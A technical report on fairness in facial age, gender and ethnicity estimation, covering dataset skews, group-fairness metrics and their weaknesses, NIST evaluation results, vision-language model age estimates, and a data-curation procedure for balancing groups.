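# Data curation and augmentation for fairer age, gender and ethnicity prediction from faces

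## How software reads age, gender and ethnicity from a face

Facial attribute estimation predicts a person's characteristics, most often age, gender or ethnicity, from a photograph of their face. It doesn't require identifying the person, unlike face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the program on a large collection of faces labelled with the right answers. Who appears in that collection, and how often, affects how well the finished program works for different people, and most public collections include some groups much more than others. One way to address this is to change the collection, either through curation, which means choosing which real photographs to include and in what numbers, or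 through augmentation, which means adding altered, edited or generated pictures.

### The three tasks

Software estimates age as a number of years or a band such as 20 to 29. Some networks predict the number directly. Others treat every year of age as a separate class, give each a probability and take the weighted average. If a face is given a 50% chance of being 30 and a 50% chance of being 34, the estimate is 32. Cao, Berend and colleagues (2020) tested two cloud products in *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation*. Microsoft's gave a single age and Amazon's gave an interval, for which they used the midpoint. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the predicted age differs from the true age, whether it is too high or too low.

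Gender classifiers almost always choose between two classes, male and female. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) acknowledge that "sex" would be the more precise word for what these programs predict, but they use "gender" because earlier studies do.

Ethnicity classifiers choose among four to seven categories, depending on the dataset. UTKFace, a collection of faces from the web, has four main ones: White, Black, Indian and Asian. FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built to be balanced, has seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from the US census categories, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few photographs. Researchers use "race" and "ethnicity" for much the same labels.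 In this report, ethnicity means the category a dataset assigns. A group is a set of people who share an age band, a gender, an ethnicity or a combination of these. A cell is one such combination within a dataset, such as Black women aged 60 to 69, together with its images.

### Training a network on labelled faces

Laboratories vary the details, but the procedure is broadly the same for all three tasks.

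1. A separate program, the face detector, finds the face in each picture, and the developers discard pictures without a usable one. Cao and colleagues removed over 10,000 of 758,613 images at this stage.
2. The software crops the picture to the face and resizes it, often to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. It aligns the face, turning and shifting it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place in every image.
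4. The developers pretrain the network on a larger and more general task. Many begin with ImageNet, 1.2 million labelled pictures of ordinary objects. Cao and colleagues pretrained on IMDB-WIKI, a big but noisy set of faces with ages.
5. They then fine-tune it. They replace the last layers with new ones that fit the task (two outputs for gender, say), run labelled faces through the network in small batches, measure how far each answer lies from its label, and nudge the weights to shrink the difference. They stop when results on a held-out validation set no longer improve.

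Krishnan and colleagues got much lower accuracy when they trained their gender networks from scratch instead of pretraining them. But pretraining can also introduce bias. Their VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate for women than for men. The same design pretrained on a face collection that was 59.7% male was more accurate for men, and they suspect that collection was the cause.

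The people in the test photographs must not appear in the training set. Some datasets contain several pictures of each person, so splitting the pictures at random puts some people in both sets. A network can then score well by matching test faces to ones it was trained on.

### Why scarce examples lead to larger errors

Fine-tuning lowers the average error over all training images, so each cell counts in proportion to its number of images. Errors on a tiny cell barely change the average, so training does little to reduce them. A tiny cell also has so few faces that the network may memorize those individuals instead of learning what people of that age and group have in common.

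The effect is visible in MORPH-2 (also written MORPH II), a set of police mugshots. In *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images*, Sandhaus and Keller (2025) trained an age estimator on MORPH-2, with no person in both the training and test sets. Its overall MAE was 2.47 years, the lowest then published for MORPH-2 under that rule. They then broke the error down by age.

| Age band | Training images | MAE (years) |
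|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 5,961 | 1.62 |
| 20–24 | 7,320 | 2.01 |
| 25–29 | 5,619 | 2.49 |
| 30–34 | 5,630 | 2.73 |
| 35–39 | 6,905 | 2.59 |
| 40–44 | 5,772 | 2.64 |
| 45–49 | 3,879 | 3.02 |
| 50–54 | 2,182 | 3.25 |
| 55–59 | 753 | 4.58 |
| 60–64 | 192 | 5.67 |
| 65–69 | 56 | 9.56 |

The three age bands above 55 hold 1,001 of the 44,269 images, or 2.3%. If the network were wrong by ten years on all 56 of the oldest faces, the average error over the whole training set would rise by less than five days. In the oldest band, the average error is 9.56 years with a standard deviation of only 1.45, which can happen only if nearly all the errors are in the same direction. The network probably underestimates these people's ages, giving ages closer to the ones that appear thousands of times in training.

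Sandhaus and Keller warn that the number of samples does not fully explain the error. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 and adults aged 40 to 44 have almost the same number of training images, yet the error for the adults is over 60% higher. Age seems to be easier to estimate from young faces. The error also does not rise steadily as the number of images falls. Going from 3,879 images to 2,182 adds only about a quarter of a year. The figure for the oldest age group is unreliable too. A fifth of the dataset was used for testing, so that figure is probably based on about 14 photographs, perhaps of three or four people.

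Gender raises the same difficulty. Women make up 15% of MORPH-2, and the MAE is about 24% lower for men than for women. Sandhaus and Keller attribute this gap to the larger number of male images. That is plausible, but the imbalance may not explain the whole gap. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, tested six age estimators and found that errors were almost always higher for female faces, for reasons it described as unknown.

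### The public datasets

Most research on these tasks draws on a handful of public collections.

| Dataset | Images | Source or content | Known skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | about 20,000 | Web, plus MORPH and CACD | Fairly even by ethnicity; 59% male in one training subset |
| FairFace | 108,501 | Mostly Flickr | Near balance by design; Middle Eastern women are 3% of training images |
| MORPH-2 | 55,134 | Police mugshots | 77% Black, 85% male, few people over 55 |
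| IMDB-WIKI | 636,022 | IMDb and Wikipedia | Not balanced; noisy; no ethnicity labels |
| APPA-REAL | 7,591 | Faces with real and apparent ages | Uneven by ethnicity |
| MegaAge-Asian | 40,000 | Asian faces | Little beyond one broad ethnicity |
| AFAD | 164,432 | Asian faces from the internet | One broad ethnicity |
| CACD | 163,446 | Internet photographs of 2,000 celebrities | Not balanced; ages 14 to 62 only |

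Reported dataset sizes vary between papers because researchers clean the files differently. For example, Cao and colleagues list 636,022 images for IMDB-WIKI, while Kärkkäinen and Joo list 500,000.

Much of the skew comes from the sources of the pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo compared the ethnic makeup of face datasets, using published counts where they existed and having workers label 3,000 random images from each of the others. Most datasets were skewed towards White faces, especially datasets of celebrities and politicians. Gender was more balanced, with most datasets 40% to 60% male. Politicians also tend to be older than the public and actors better looking, and professional photographers take many of their pictures. Web searches for a phrase such as "Asian boy" may return stereotypical images.

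The datasets also overlap. Kärkkäinen and Joo list MORPH and CACD among the sources of UTKFace, so a model trained on UTKFace and tested on CACD may have already seen some of the test data. The age labels differ in quality too. CACD's labels are the year of the photograph minus the celebrity's birth year, which can be a year off even when both dates are right. Some other datasets rely on people guessing.

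### Gender Shades and what followed

Concern about group differences in these systems became widespread with *Gender Shades*, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, 44.6% of them women, and sorted it by skin type and gender. They used the portraits to test commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Krishnan and colleagues report accuracy gaps of 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++.

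The audit showed the gap but not its cause, because outsiders could not see the training photographs or the networks. In a later study, Vidya Muthukumar tested the most obvious possible cause, skin tone, by changing it in the benchmark's portraits while keeping every other feature fixed. An open-source classifier's predictions barely changed. Skin tone alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the portraits came from only two broad populations.

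Other researchers tried to improve the training data, and FairFace is the best-known result. Meanwhile, companies withdrew or restricted their products. Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote in 2019 that most commercial providers had stopped offering a race classifier. In 2020 IBM gave up its face recognition products, a decision Cao and colleagues attribute to publicity about unfair behaviour, and Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its service. Commercial use of age estimation, however, grew.

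### Uses in 2026, and what an error does to a person

Shops and websites now use age estimation to keep children from buying cigarettes and alcohol or opening adult-only pages (The Week, *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum*). In north-west England, the Cumbria and Lancashire police forces provide age estimation devices to businesses that fail test purchases (McConvey, 2026, *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices to help retailers meet alcohol rules*).

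Because age estimates are off by a few years, operators add a safety margin. Under "Challenge 25", which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining facial age estimation*, anyone who appears younger than 25 must prove their age another way, even where the legal limit is 18. This affects many adults, and group-specific errors determine which ones. If a model estimates one group as four years too young, a 28-year-old from that group is read as 24 and must show a document every time or be refused, while a 28-year-old whose age is estimated correctly is admitted without one. Errors in the other direction admit people the check is meant to exclude, such as a 17-year-old whom the model reads as 25.

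Errors in age estimation can do more harm at a border. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) sets out how the British government might use estimates when an asylum seeker says they are a child, and Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned start. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed a leaked internal evaluation and found that the system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on the poor-quality images typical of border settings. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), the Home Office's tests also showed worse performance on some groups, notably Africans. A child whom officials treat as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses the right to have a responsible adult present at interview. Officers already make this mistake without software.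 In an inspectors' sample, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and 22 turned out to be children. An algorithm that errs more on African faces would distribute such mistakes less evenly across ethnic groups.

The other main use is labelling large collections of images. Social scientists and marketers run classifiers over profile pictures to learn who posts, shares or buys. Errors here usually go unnoticed, even by the people mislabelled. If a classifier records one in four women of some group as men and gets all the men right, a collection of that group's pictures split evenly between the sexes will look 37.5% female. Any policy based on that figure will be based on a wrong count.

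### Where developers can intervene

Developers can address such gaps in three ways. They can change which faces are in the training data. They can change the training objective, the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes, for instance by giving errors on small cells more weight or by adding a penalty when predictions for different groups diverge. Or they can keep the network as it is and change the decision threshold, the value at which an estimate becomes a yes or a no. If a shop raises its age threshold from 18 to 25, fewer minors get through, but the estimates stay as unequal as before. In principle, an operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but would need to know which group each customer belongs to.

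Curation and augmentation change the data but not the objective or the threshold, so they can be used with almost any network. However, someone has to find, label or make photographs for the combinations of age, gender and ethnicity that have too few.

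## Measuring whether a model is equally accurate for every group

To show that a change to the training set has closed an accuracy gap between groups, developers need test photographs labeled by group and a measure for comparing the groups. Researchers use many such measures, and *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that conclusions about a model's fairness varied with the measure. The disagreement grew when the researchers regrouped the people or changed the decision threshold.

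### Errors in predicted age

The most direct measure for age is the MAE of each group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ test photographs, and person $i$ has true age $y_i$ and predicted age $\hat{y}_i$, then

$$\text{MAE}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

and the gap between two groups is the difference between their MAEs. The MAE counts the same eight years whether the model reads a 17-year-old as 25 or a 25-year-old as 17, though only the first mistake lets a minor past an age check.

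The signed error keeps the direction. It is the same sum without the absolute value:

$$\text{signed error}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

A negative signed error means that the model underestimates the group's age on average. In *VLAgeBench*, Sajib, Morol and colleagues (2026) computed both measures for three vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept pictures as well as text. On FG-NET, a collection of 1,002 photographs of 82 people aged 0 to 69, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an MAE of 3.73 years and a signed error of −3.27 years, which implies that underestimates made up about 94% of the total error. Comparing groups requires both measures because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the signed error. On UTKFace, for example, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 Vision had a signed error of 0.01 years but an MAE of 7.58 years.

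Percentage errors are a poor substitute because they aren't meaningful when the recorded age is zero. FG-NET includes babies with that recorded age, and the average percentage errors on it were in the hundreds of millions or more.

### Errors in predicted gender or ethnicity

For classifiers, the counterpart of a group's MAE is its true positive rate (TPR). For class $c$ and group $g$,

$$\text{TPR}_{c,g} = P(\hat{Y} = c \mid Y = c,\ G = g)$$

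where $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. The TPR gap is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same network on several face collections. The version that they trained on UTKFace recognized 88.2% of East Asian women as women but only 55.0% of Black women, a TPR gap of 33.2 points.

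Equalized odds is stricter, requiring groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people outside a class whom the model wrongly puts in it. If the model predicts only two genders, the men it classifies as women are the men it fails to recognize as men. So equalized odds holds when the true positive rates for women and for men are each the same in every group.

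Bahiru and colleagues define equalized odds in this way but then calculate something else, the largest log ratio between two groups' overall accuracies:

$$\epsilon = \max_{j,k}\left|\log \frac{\text{Acc}_j}{\text{Acc}_k}\right|$$

Their own results show why this is not equivalent. The UTKFace version recognized 83.0% of White women and 80.1% of White men, against 76.0% of Indian women and 89.0% of Indian men. If each group is half women, overall accuracy is 81.6% for White people and 82.5% for Indian people, and the log ratio is about 0.01, close to a perfect 0. But accuracy was 7 points lower for Indian women than for White women, and 9 points higher for Indian men than for White men. Summing the absolute gaps for the two true classes, as *FineFACE* (2024) does for other facial attributes, gives about 16 points.

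Disparate impact compares how often the model gives a certain answer, whether or not the answer is right:

$$\text{DI} = \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{unprivileged group})}{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{privileged group})}$$

A value of 1.0 means parity. The measure comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer should select people from a protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group (*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 2026). Researchers on face models have adopted the same threshold, 0.8.

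Disparate impact is a poor fit for gender classification. A positive decision in hiring is something people want, while in a gender classifier it is whichever answer the researchers coded as 1. The metric also ignores differences in the share of women in each group's test photographs. Suppose 60% of one group's photographs show women and 45% of another's do. A perfect classifier would have a disparate impact of 0.75 and fail the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8. The metric can also hide errors. If two groups are each half women, and the model misclassifies a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men in one group but nobody in the other, it still labels half of each group female and scores 1.0.

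The ratio also depends on how the reference group is chosen. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) fixes the two groups in advance instead of picking the lowest and highest rates after seeing the results. With a fixed reference group, the ratio can exceed 1, and 1.25 is as unequal as 0.8, so checking only for values below 0.8 misses disparities in the other direction.

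In employment law, "selection rate" means the share of applicants an employer selects. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a study of gender classifiers, uses the term differently:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{lower accuracy}}{\text{higher accuracy}}$$

In this report, selection rate means the lowest accuracy for any group divided by the highest. The study treats a selection rate of 80% or more as a sign of mitigated bias, which is lenient. A classifier that is right for 99% of men and 80% of women has a selection rate of 81% and meets this threshold, although it misclassifies women twenty times as often as men.

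### Differences, ratios and the worst-served group

The result in that example depends on whether one compares successes or failures, and whether one subtracts or divides. Suppose model A is wrong for 1% of one group and 3% of another, and model B is wrong for 10% and 14%. Model A is fairer by subtraction (a gap of 2 points against 4), but model B is fairer by division (a ratio of 1.4 against 3). *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compares five face recognition models and finds that different measures of bias rank them differently. Ratios of error rates also become infinite when the best-served group has no errors.

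Some researchers look at the spread over all groups. *FineFACE* uses the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies, which it calls the degree of bias. It also gives the accuracy of the worst-served group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is the only measure here that a developer can't improve by lowering accuracy for other groups. However, it is also the noisiest, because it usually comes from the smallest group in the test set.

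Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, use a measure that covers all three tasks at once, the cross-attribute accuracy disparity. They take one attribute $T$ that the model predicts and another attribute $S$ that divides people into groups:

$$\Delta(T,S) = \max_{s}\ \text{Acc}(T \mid S = s) - \min_{s}\ \text{Acc}(T \mid S = s)$$

If $T$ is gender and $S$ is ethnicity, and the model gets gender right for 97% of White, 94% of Asian and 88% of Black people, the disparity is 0.09. Gender, ethnicity and age give six ordered pairs of $T$ and $S$, and the final figure is the average disparity across them. Before any training meant to reduce disparity, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B had a final figure of about 0.18 on generated faces.

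Because $S$ is a single attribute, the measure can miss gaps between cells, which are combinations of attributes. Suppose four cells are equal in size, and a model estimates age correctly for 80% of White men, 100% of White women, 100% of Black men and 80% of Black women. Accuracy is then 90% for men, women, White people and Black people, so the disparity is zero by gender and by ethnicity. Any measure that splits people by one attribute at a time, including a per-group MAE, can miss gaps in the same way.

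### The fairness score for age

Cao and colleagues proposed a single fairness figure for age estimation, which later parts of this report rely on. They compare the groups separately at each true age, in four steps.

1. Take all the test photographs of people whose true age is $a$. For each group $g$, average the model's predictions. Call the result $P_g(a)$.
2. For every pair of groups $j$ and $k$, check whether the two averages lie close together:

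$$K_{jk}(a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |P_j(a) - P_k(a)| < \frac{t}{2}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

3. Count age $a$ as fair only if every pair passes. With $m$ groups there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$F(a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{j<k} K_{jk}(a) = \frac{m(m-1)}{2}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

4. The fairness score is the percentage of the $n$ ages that count as fair:

$$p = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{a} F(a)$$

They evaluate 100 ages and set $t$ to 3 years. They justify that number by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which contains no such figure.

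The formulas above come from the paper's appendix, which uses a limit of 1.5 years. The main text instead requires the mean distance between groups to be below 3 years. Suppose that at true age 30 the average predictions for three groups are 29.1, 30.2 and 31.0. The largest difference is 1.9 years, so age 30 counts as fair under the 3-year limit but not under the appendix formula. If "mean distance" means the average over the three pairs (1.1, 0.8 and 1.9), the result is 1.27 years, which is below both limits.

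The halving may have begun as a rule that every group must lie within 1.5 years of a common midpoint, which would keep the extremes within 3 years of each other. But the formula applies the 1.5-year limit to pairs of groups. The published scores alone don't show which limit was used. The stricter limit can lower a score but never raise it, so a 70 under one version is not comparable with a 70 under the other.

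Under either limit the score has weaknesses.

The score does not measure accuracy. A program that answers "40" for every face scores 100 because it gives all groups the same average at every age. A model that overestimates everyone's age by ten years also scores 100. Similarly, Marcel notes in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* that inaccurate face recognition models can appear fair because their error rates are uniformly high.

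Comparing the average predicted age across groups can miss differences in accuracy. Suppose a model predicts 30 for every 30-year-old in group A, but in group B it predicts 20 for half of the 30-year-olds and 40 for the other half. The average prediction is 30 in both groups, so the comparison rates the model as fair at that age, even though its mean absolute error (MAE) is zero for group A and ten years for group B.

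**Chance strongly affects this score.** Suppose a model treats two groups identically, its errors at any given age have a standard deviation of six years, and the test set has ten photographs per group at each age. The two groups' averages will fall within the 1.5-year limit at only about 42% of ages, so the model scores about 42. With 100 photographs per group at each age, it scores about 92. Test sets usually contain few very old people, so the results above age 80 or so are mostly noise, yet each of those ages counts as much as age 30.

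Scores fall as the number of groups grows, because every pair of groups must pass. Two genders form one pair, while four ethnic groups form six. In nearly all of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, the score for ethnicity is below the score for gender, and some of that difference may come from the number of pairs rather than from the models.

The score is still useful for comparing models on the same photographs and groups, as long as the MAE is reported with it. Cao and colleagues report the MAE only for the whole test set, not for each group.

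### Levelling down

Most of these measures improve when the best-served group does worse. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 5% of men and 15% of women. One new training set changes the error rates to 5% for men and 8% for women, and another changes them to 12% and 15%. Both reduce the gap from 10 points to 3, but the second makes the classifier less accurate for men and no more accurate for women. Philosophers call closing a gap this way levelling down.

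Worst-group accuracy shows this, because it stays at 85% in the second case. So does the drop in accuracy after the change. *Fairness Without Labels* counts a reduction in bias as effective only when the selection rate and the overall accuracy both rise. That rules out the obvious cases, but overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls.

In practice, changes tend to help some groups and hurt others. When Bahiru and colleagues replaced FairFace with a more balanced collection of their own, the TPR gap among women fell from 19.5 points to 8.9. TPR rose 7.1 points for Black women, the worst-served group, and fell 3.5 points for East Asian women, the best-served, so about a third of the reduction in the gap came from worse results for East Asian women. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for, and readers can judge it only when a study reports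 each group's results before and after the change.

### The NIST evaluation

The largest public test of age estimation is the one run by NIST. It has no closing date. Developers send in an algorithm when they like, at most once every four months, and NIST keeps updating its report. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, describe the first round, which used about eleven million photographs from US government files. The photographs are of four types:

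- visa photographs from consular offices in Mexico
- mugshots taken after arrests in the United States
- application photographs from immigration offices, with people from all over the world
- pictures of travellers at US border crossings.

The type of photo alone changes the error considerably. For people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from the German company Cognitec had an MAE of 2.4 years on mugshots, 2.5 on application photographs, 2.6 on visa photographs and 3.1 on photographs taken at the border. An algorithm from the Czech Technical University did worse on mugshots (3.5) than on border photographs (3.3). Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best throughout, because the rankings changed with sex, region of birth, age and image quality.

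Age estimation became more accurate between 2014 and 2024. The best algorithm in 2014 had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. On the same visa photographs, the lowest MAE in the 2024 report was 3.1 years. Rijo's September 2026 explainer gives a NIST mean error of 3.08 years.

NIST doesn't have ethnicity labels, so it breaks results down by sex and region of birth. Region of birth is a rough stand-in for ethnicity, because people born in one region can belong to many ethnic groups. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in the 15 May 2026 edition of NIST's results had smaller gaps between groups and smaller errors overall. NIST marks a group's result in yellow when its mean absolute error (MAE) reaches 3.5 years. A new algorithm from the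 Slovak company Innovatrics brought the MAE for both East African men and East African women below that threshold, and it had low errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe. Cognitec's newest algorithm also reduced its error for East African women.

*NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the ranking of age estimation algorithms changes with demographics, image resolution, the age threshold and the weight given to each age.

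### False positives for minors

Hanaoka and colleagues point out that mean absolute error (MAE) is the wrong measure for an age check because it doesn't count how many estimates are far too high. For "Challenge 25", they measure the false positive rate, the share of people aged 14 to 17 whom the algorithm estimates to be over 25. These minors would pass the check without showing a document.

A modest gap in MAE can become a large gap in this rate. Suppose a model's age estimates for 17-year-olds in two groups follow a bell curve centred on the true age, and the model admits someone only if it overestimates their age by at least eight years. Group A has an MAE of 2.4 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3, and the model admits about 0.4% of the group. Group B has an MAE of 3.2 years and a standard deviation of 4, and the model admits about 2.3%. An MAE one-third higher therefore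 produces about six times the false positive rate.

Bias in one direction has the same effect. If group B's errors had a standard deviation of 3 years, like group A's, but the model overestimated its members' ages by two years on average, the false positive rate would again be about 2.3%, while the MAE would be only 2.9 years.

In the May 2026 edition, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25, at 0.017 plus or minus 0.010, which means about 17 in every thousand minors were wrongly classed as old enough to pass. Errors against adults can be higher for men than for women. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm from Onfido, an identity-checking firm that belongs to Entrust, had a false negative rate (the share of people old enough to pass whom it classes as too young) of 0.060 for women and 0.128 for men. The rate for men was more than twice the rate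 for women, even though these were the lowest and second-lowest rates so far in the evaluation.

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a model that flags registrations where the face doesn't match the claimed age. Its MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, with the widest differences between ages 15 and 20. The researchers attribute the gap partly to cosmetics and styling that hide signs of age. Residents are more likely to notice being sent to manual review than a difference of a third of a year in average error, so the researchers want audits to compare how often each group is sent to review, especially people aged 60 and over. They also had 42 photographs of 26 transgender people, which they judged too few to report on separately.

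### Vision-language models

People can upload a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask for the person's age. In *VLAgeBench*, Sajib and colleagues tested three such models, all from 2024. The lowest mean absolute error was 4.93 years on UTKFace, from GPT-4o, and 3.40 years on FG-NET, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers mention disparities between demographic groups but report results only for each dataset as a whole.

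*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) breaks its results down by group and includes a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its tests. It uses 120 images per group from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of 3,011 people. An answer counted as correct if it was within five years of the true age. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

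| Model | All ages | 18–29 | 40–49 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3n | 51.2 | 74.2 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 38.5 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 32.5 | 57.5 | 21.7 | 12.5 |

With 120 images, a figure near 50% can be off by about nine points by chance, so Gemini's results for the two younger bands are not clearly different. In the other three models, the drop for people over 70 is too large to be chance. Much of it comes from the models' tendency to predict round numbers. Qwen predicted "60" for 65% of the people over 70, and Phi-4 did so for 63%, which is at least ten years too young in every case. Both are small models whose weights anyone can download, as is Gemma 3n, which was far better with young adults than with anyone over 40.

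Gender was much easier for all four. Gemini recognized 99.2% of men and 94.2% of women, which gives a selection rate of 0.95, well above the 80% mark. It misclassified seven women and one man, and with so few errors, the difference could be partly due to chance.

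## Choosing and balancing real photographs

Curation starts with counting who is already in a collection. Developers can then discard some photographs, merge several collections, or collect photographs of the groups they lack.

### Counting who is there

Before building a dataset of their own, called BalancedFace, Bahiru and colleagues audited five widely used face collections with two scores. They listed the groups a collection ought to contain: three genders (male, female and other), nine ethnicities and ten age bands. Inclusivity is the average share of these groups that appear at all:

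$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{|s_d|}{|S_d|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of three attributes, $|S_d|$ is the number of listed groups for attribute $d$, and $|s_d|$ is the number of those groups with at least one photograph in the collection. A collection with men and women, seven of the ethnicities and eight of the age bands scores (0.67 + 0.78 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.75.

Diversity compares the sizes of the cells. If cell $i$ holds $|g_i|$ of the $N$ images, its share is $GRS_i = |g_i|/N$, and

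$$D = \frac{\min_i GRS_i}{\max_i GRS_i}$$

If the smallest cell has 30 images and the largest has 3,000, diversity is 0.01. The other cells don't affect the score, so one cell with 30 images lowers it as much as a hundred such cells would. Applied strictly, the formula gives zero if any cell is empty. Bahiru and colleagues found no usable images for the "other" gender, so they presumably left out empty cells.

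FairFace and UTKFace scored best in the audit, which still found ages 0 to 2, people over 70 and Southeast Asians missing. The absence of Southeast Asians is odd, because FairFace has a category for them. These scores depend on how the auditors map each dataset's labels onto their own categories.

Neither score takes account of where the photographs came from. A collection could score 1.0 on both with pictures from a single studio.

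### Why one source is not enough

Cao and colleagues measured how much the source matters with a cross-dataset test, which tests a model on images from a source not used to train it. They trained two networks, AlexNet and DEX-VGG, on each of four collections and tested every model on all four. The table gives the average MAE of the two networks.

| Training collection | MAE on the same collection (years) | Average MAE on the other three (years) |
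|---|---|---|
| MORPH-2 | 2.69 | 10.10 |
| MegaAge-Asian | 5.03 | 9.77 |
| UTKFace | 5.23 | 8.07 |
| APPA-REAL | 7.27 | 8.74 |

Models trained on MORPH-2 had by far the lowest error on mugshots, but their error nearly quadrupled on other photographs. Models trained on UTKFace, the most ethnically mixed of the four datasets, generalized better.

The detailed results suggest that the kind of photograph affects how well a model generalizes at least as much as ethnic balance does. The APPA-REAL models had a lower error on MORPH-2 (6.5 and 6.4 years) than on unseen pictures from APPA-REAL itself (7.6 and 7.0), although APPA-REAL is 88% White and MORPH-2 about 80% Black. A change of ethnicity alone therefore can't explain those errors. MORPH-2 consists of mugshots, which have uniform poses and lighting and include few old people, and it was the easiest outside test for every model trained elsewhere.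 UTKFace also had an advantage, since some of its images come from MORPH.

Still, a model trained on one source does badly on others, and that is a good reason to pool sources.

### Cao and colleagues' curation procedure

Simply merging the collections would preserve their skews. Most Black adults in the pool would come from police mugshots and most Asian faces from MegaAge-Asian, so a network might confuse a group's appearance with the style of its photographs. Cao and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that balances groups at every year of age and spreads each group's images across the sources.

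Let $n_{a,g}$ be the number of photographs of group $g$ at age $a$ in all sources together. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Count $n_{a,g}$ for every age and group.
2. Set an upper limit. For each group, list its counts at all ages and find the 80th percentile. The lowest of these values is the limit, $M$.
3. Set a lower limit in the same way, using the 20th percentile of each group's counts. The highest of these values is the limit, $m$.
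4. At each age, take the count of the smallest group as the target for all groups, and move it inside the limits if it falls outside:

$$T_a = \min\left(M,\ \max\left(m,\ \min_g n_{a,g}\right)\right)$$

5. Divide the target by the number of sources to get each source's share.
6. For each group, sort the sources by how many photographs they have in that cell. Starting with the smallest, take a random selection equal to the share, or everything if the source has fewer.
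7. Pass any shortfall on to the sources that remain.

Suppose the smallest group has 900 photographs at age 30 and the upper limit is 600. The target drops to 600, and each of the four sources should supply 150 per group. One source has only 40 pictures of a particular group, so it gives all 40. The missing 110 are split among the other three, which supply about 187 each. (The published pseudocode doesn't spell out the split, but an equal one is the natural reading.)

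The upper limit stops well-photographed ages from dominating, and Cao and colleagues say it also prevents overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images. The lower limit matters most at old ages, where photographs are scarce. If the smallest group has 12 photographs at age 85 and the lower limit is 60, the target rises to 60. The smallest group still has only 12, so each of the other groups outnumbers it five to one. The procedure accepts this imbalance because without the lower limit, every group would be cut to 12, leaving the network very few photographs to learn from at that age.

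Curation also seems to have left considerable imbalance elsewhere. The four collections hold about 122,600 images before cleaning, and the curated set has 107,404, so curation discarded at most one image in eight. By the published counts, the pool contains roughly 27,000 White faces, more than 45,000 Black faces and about as many Asian faces. Equal totals for the three groups would have required discarding far more images.

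### How much each part of the procedure gained

Cao and colleagues compared their procedure with three alternatives. "None" is the average of the models trained on one collection each. "Random" picks as many images from the pool as the curated set contains, at random. "Age only" balances age but not ethnicity or gender. The fairness score is the percentage of ages at which all groups' average predictions are close together.

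| Setting | Fairness score, gender | Fairness score, ethnicity | MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.25 | 23.38 | 5.05 |
| Random | 76.50 | 50.25 | 4.03 |
| Age only | 78.50 | 63.50 | 4.06 |
| Full procedure | 81.00 | 67.50 | 4.00 |

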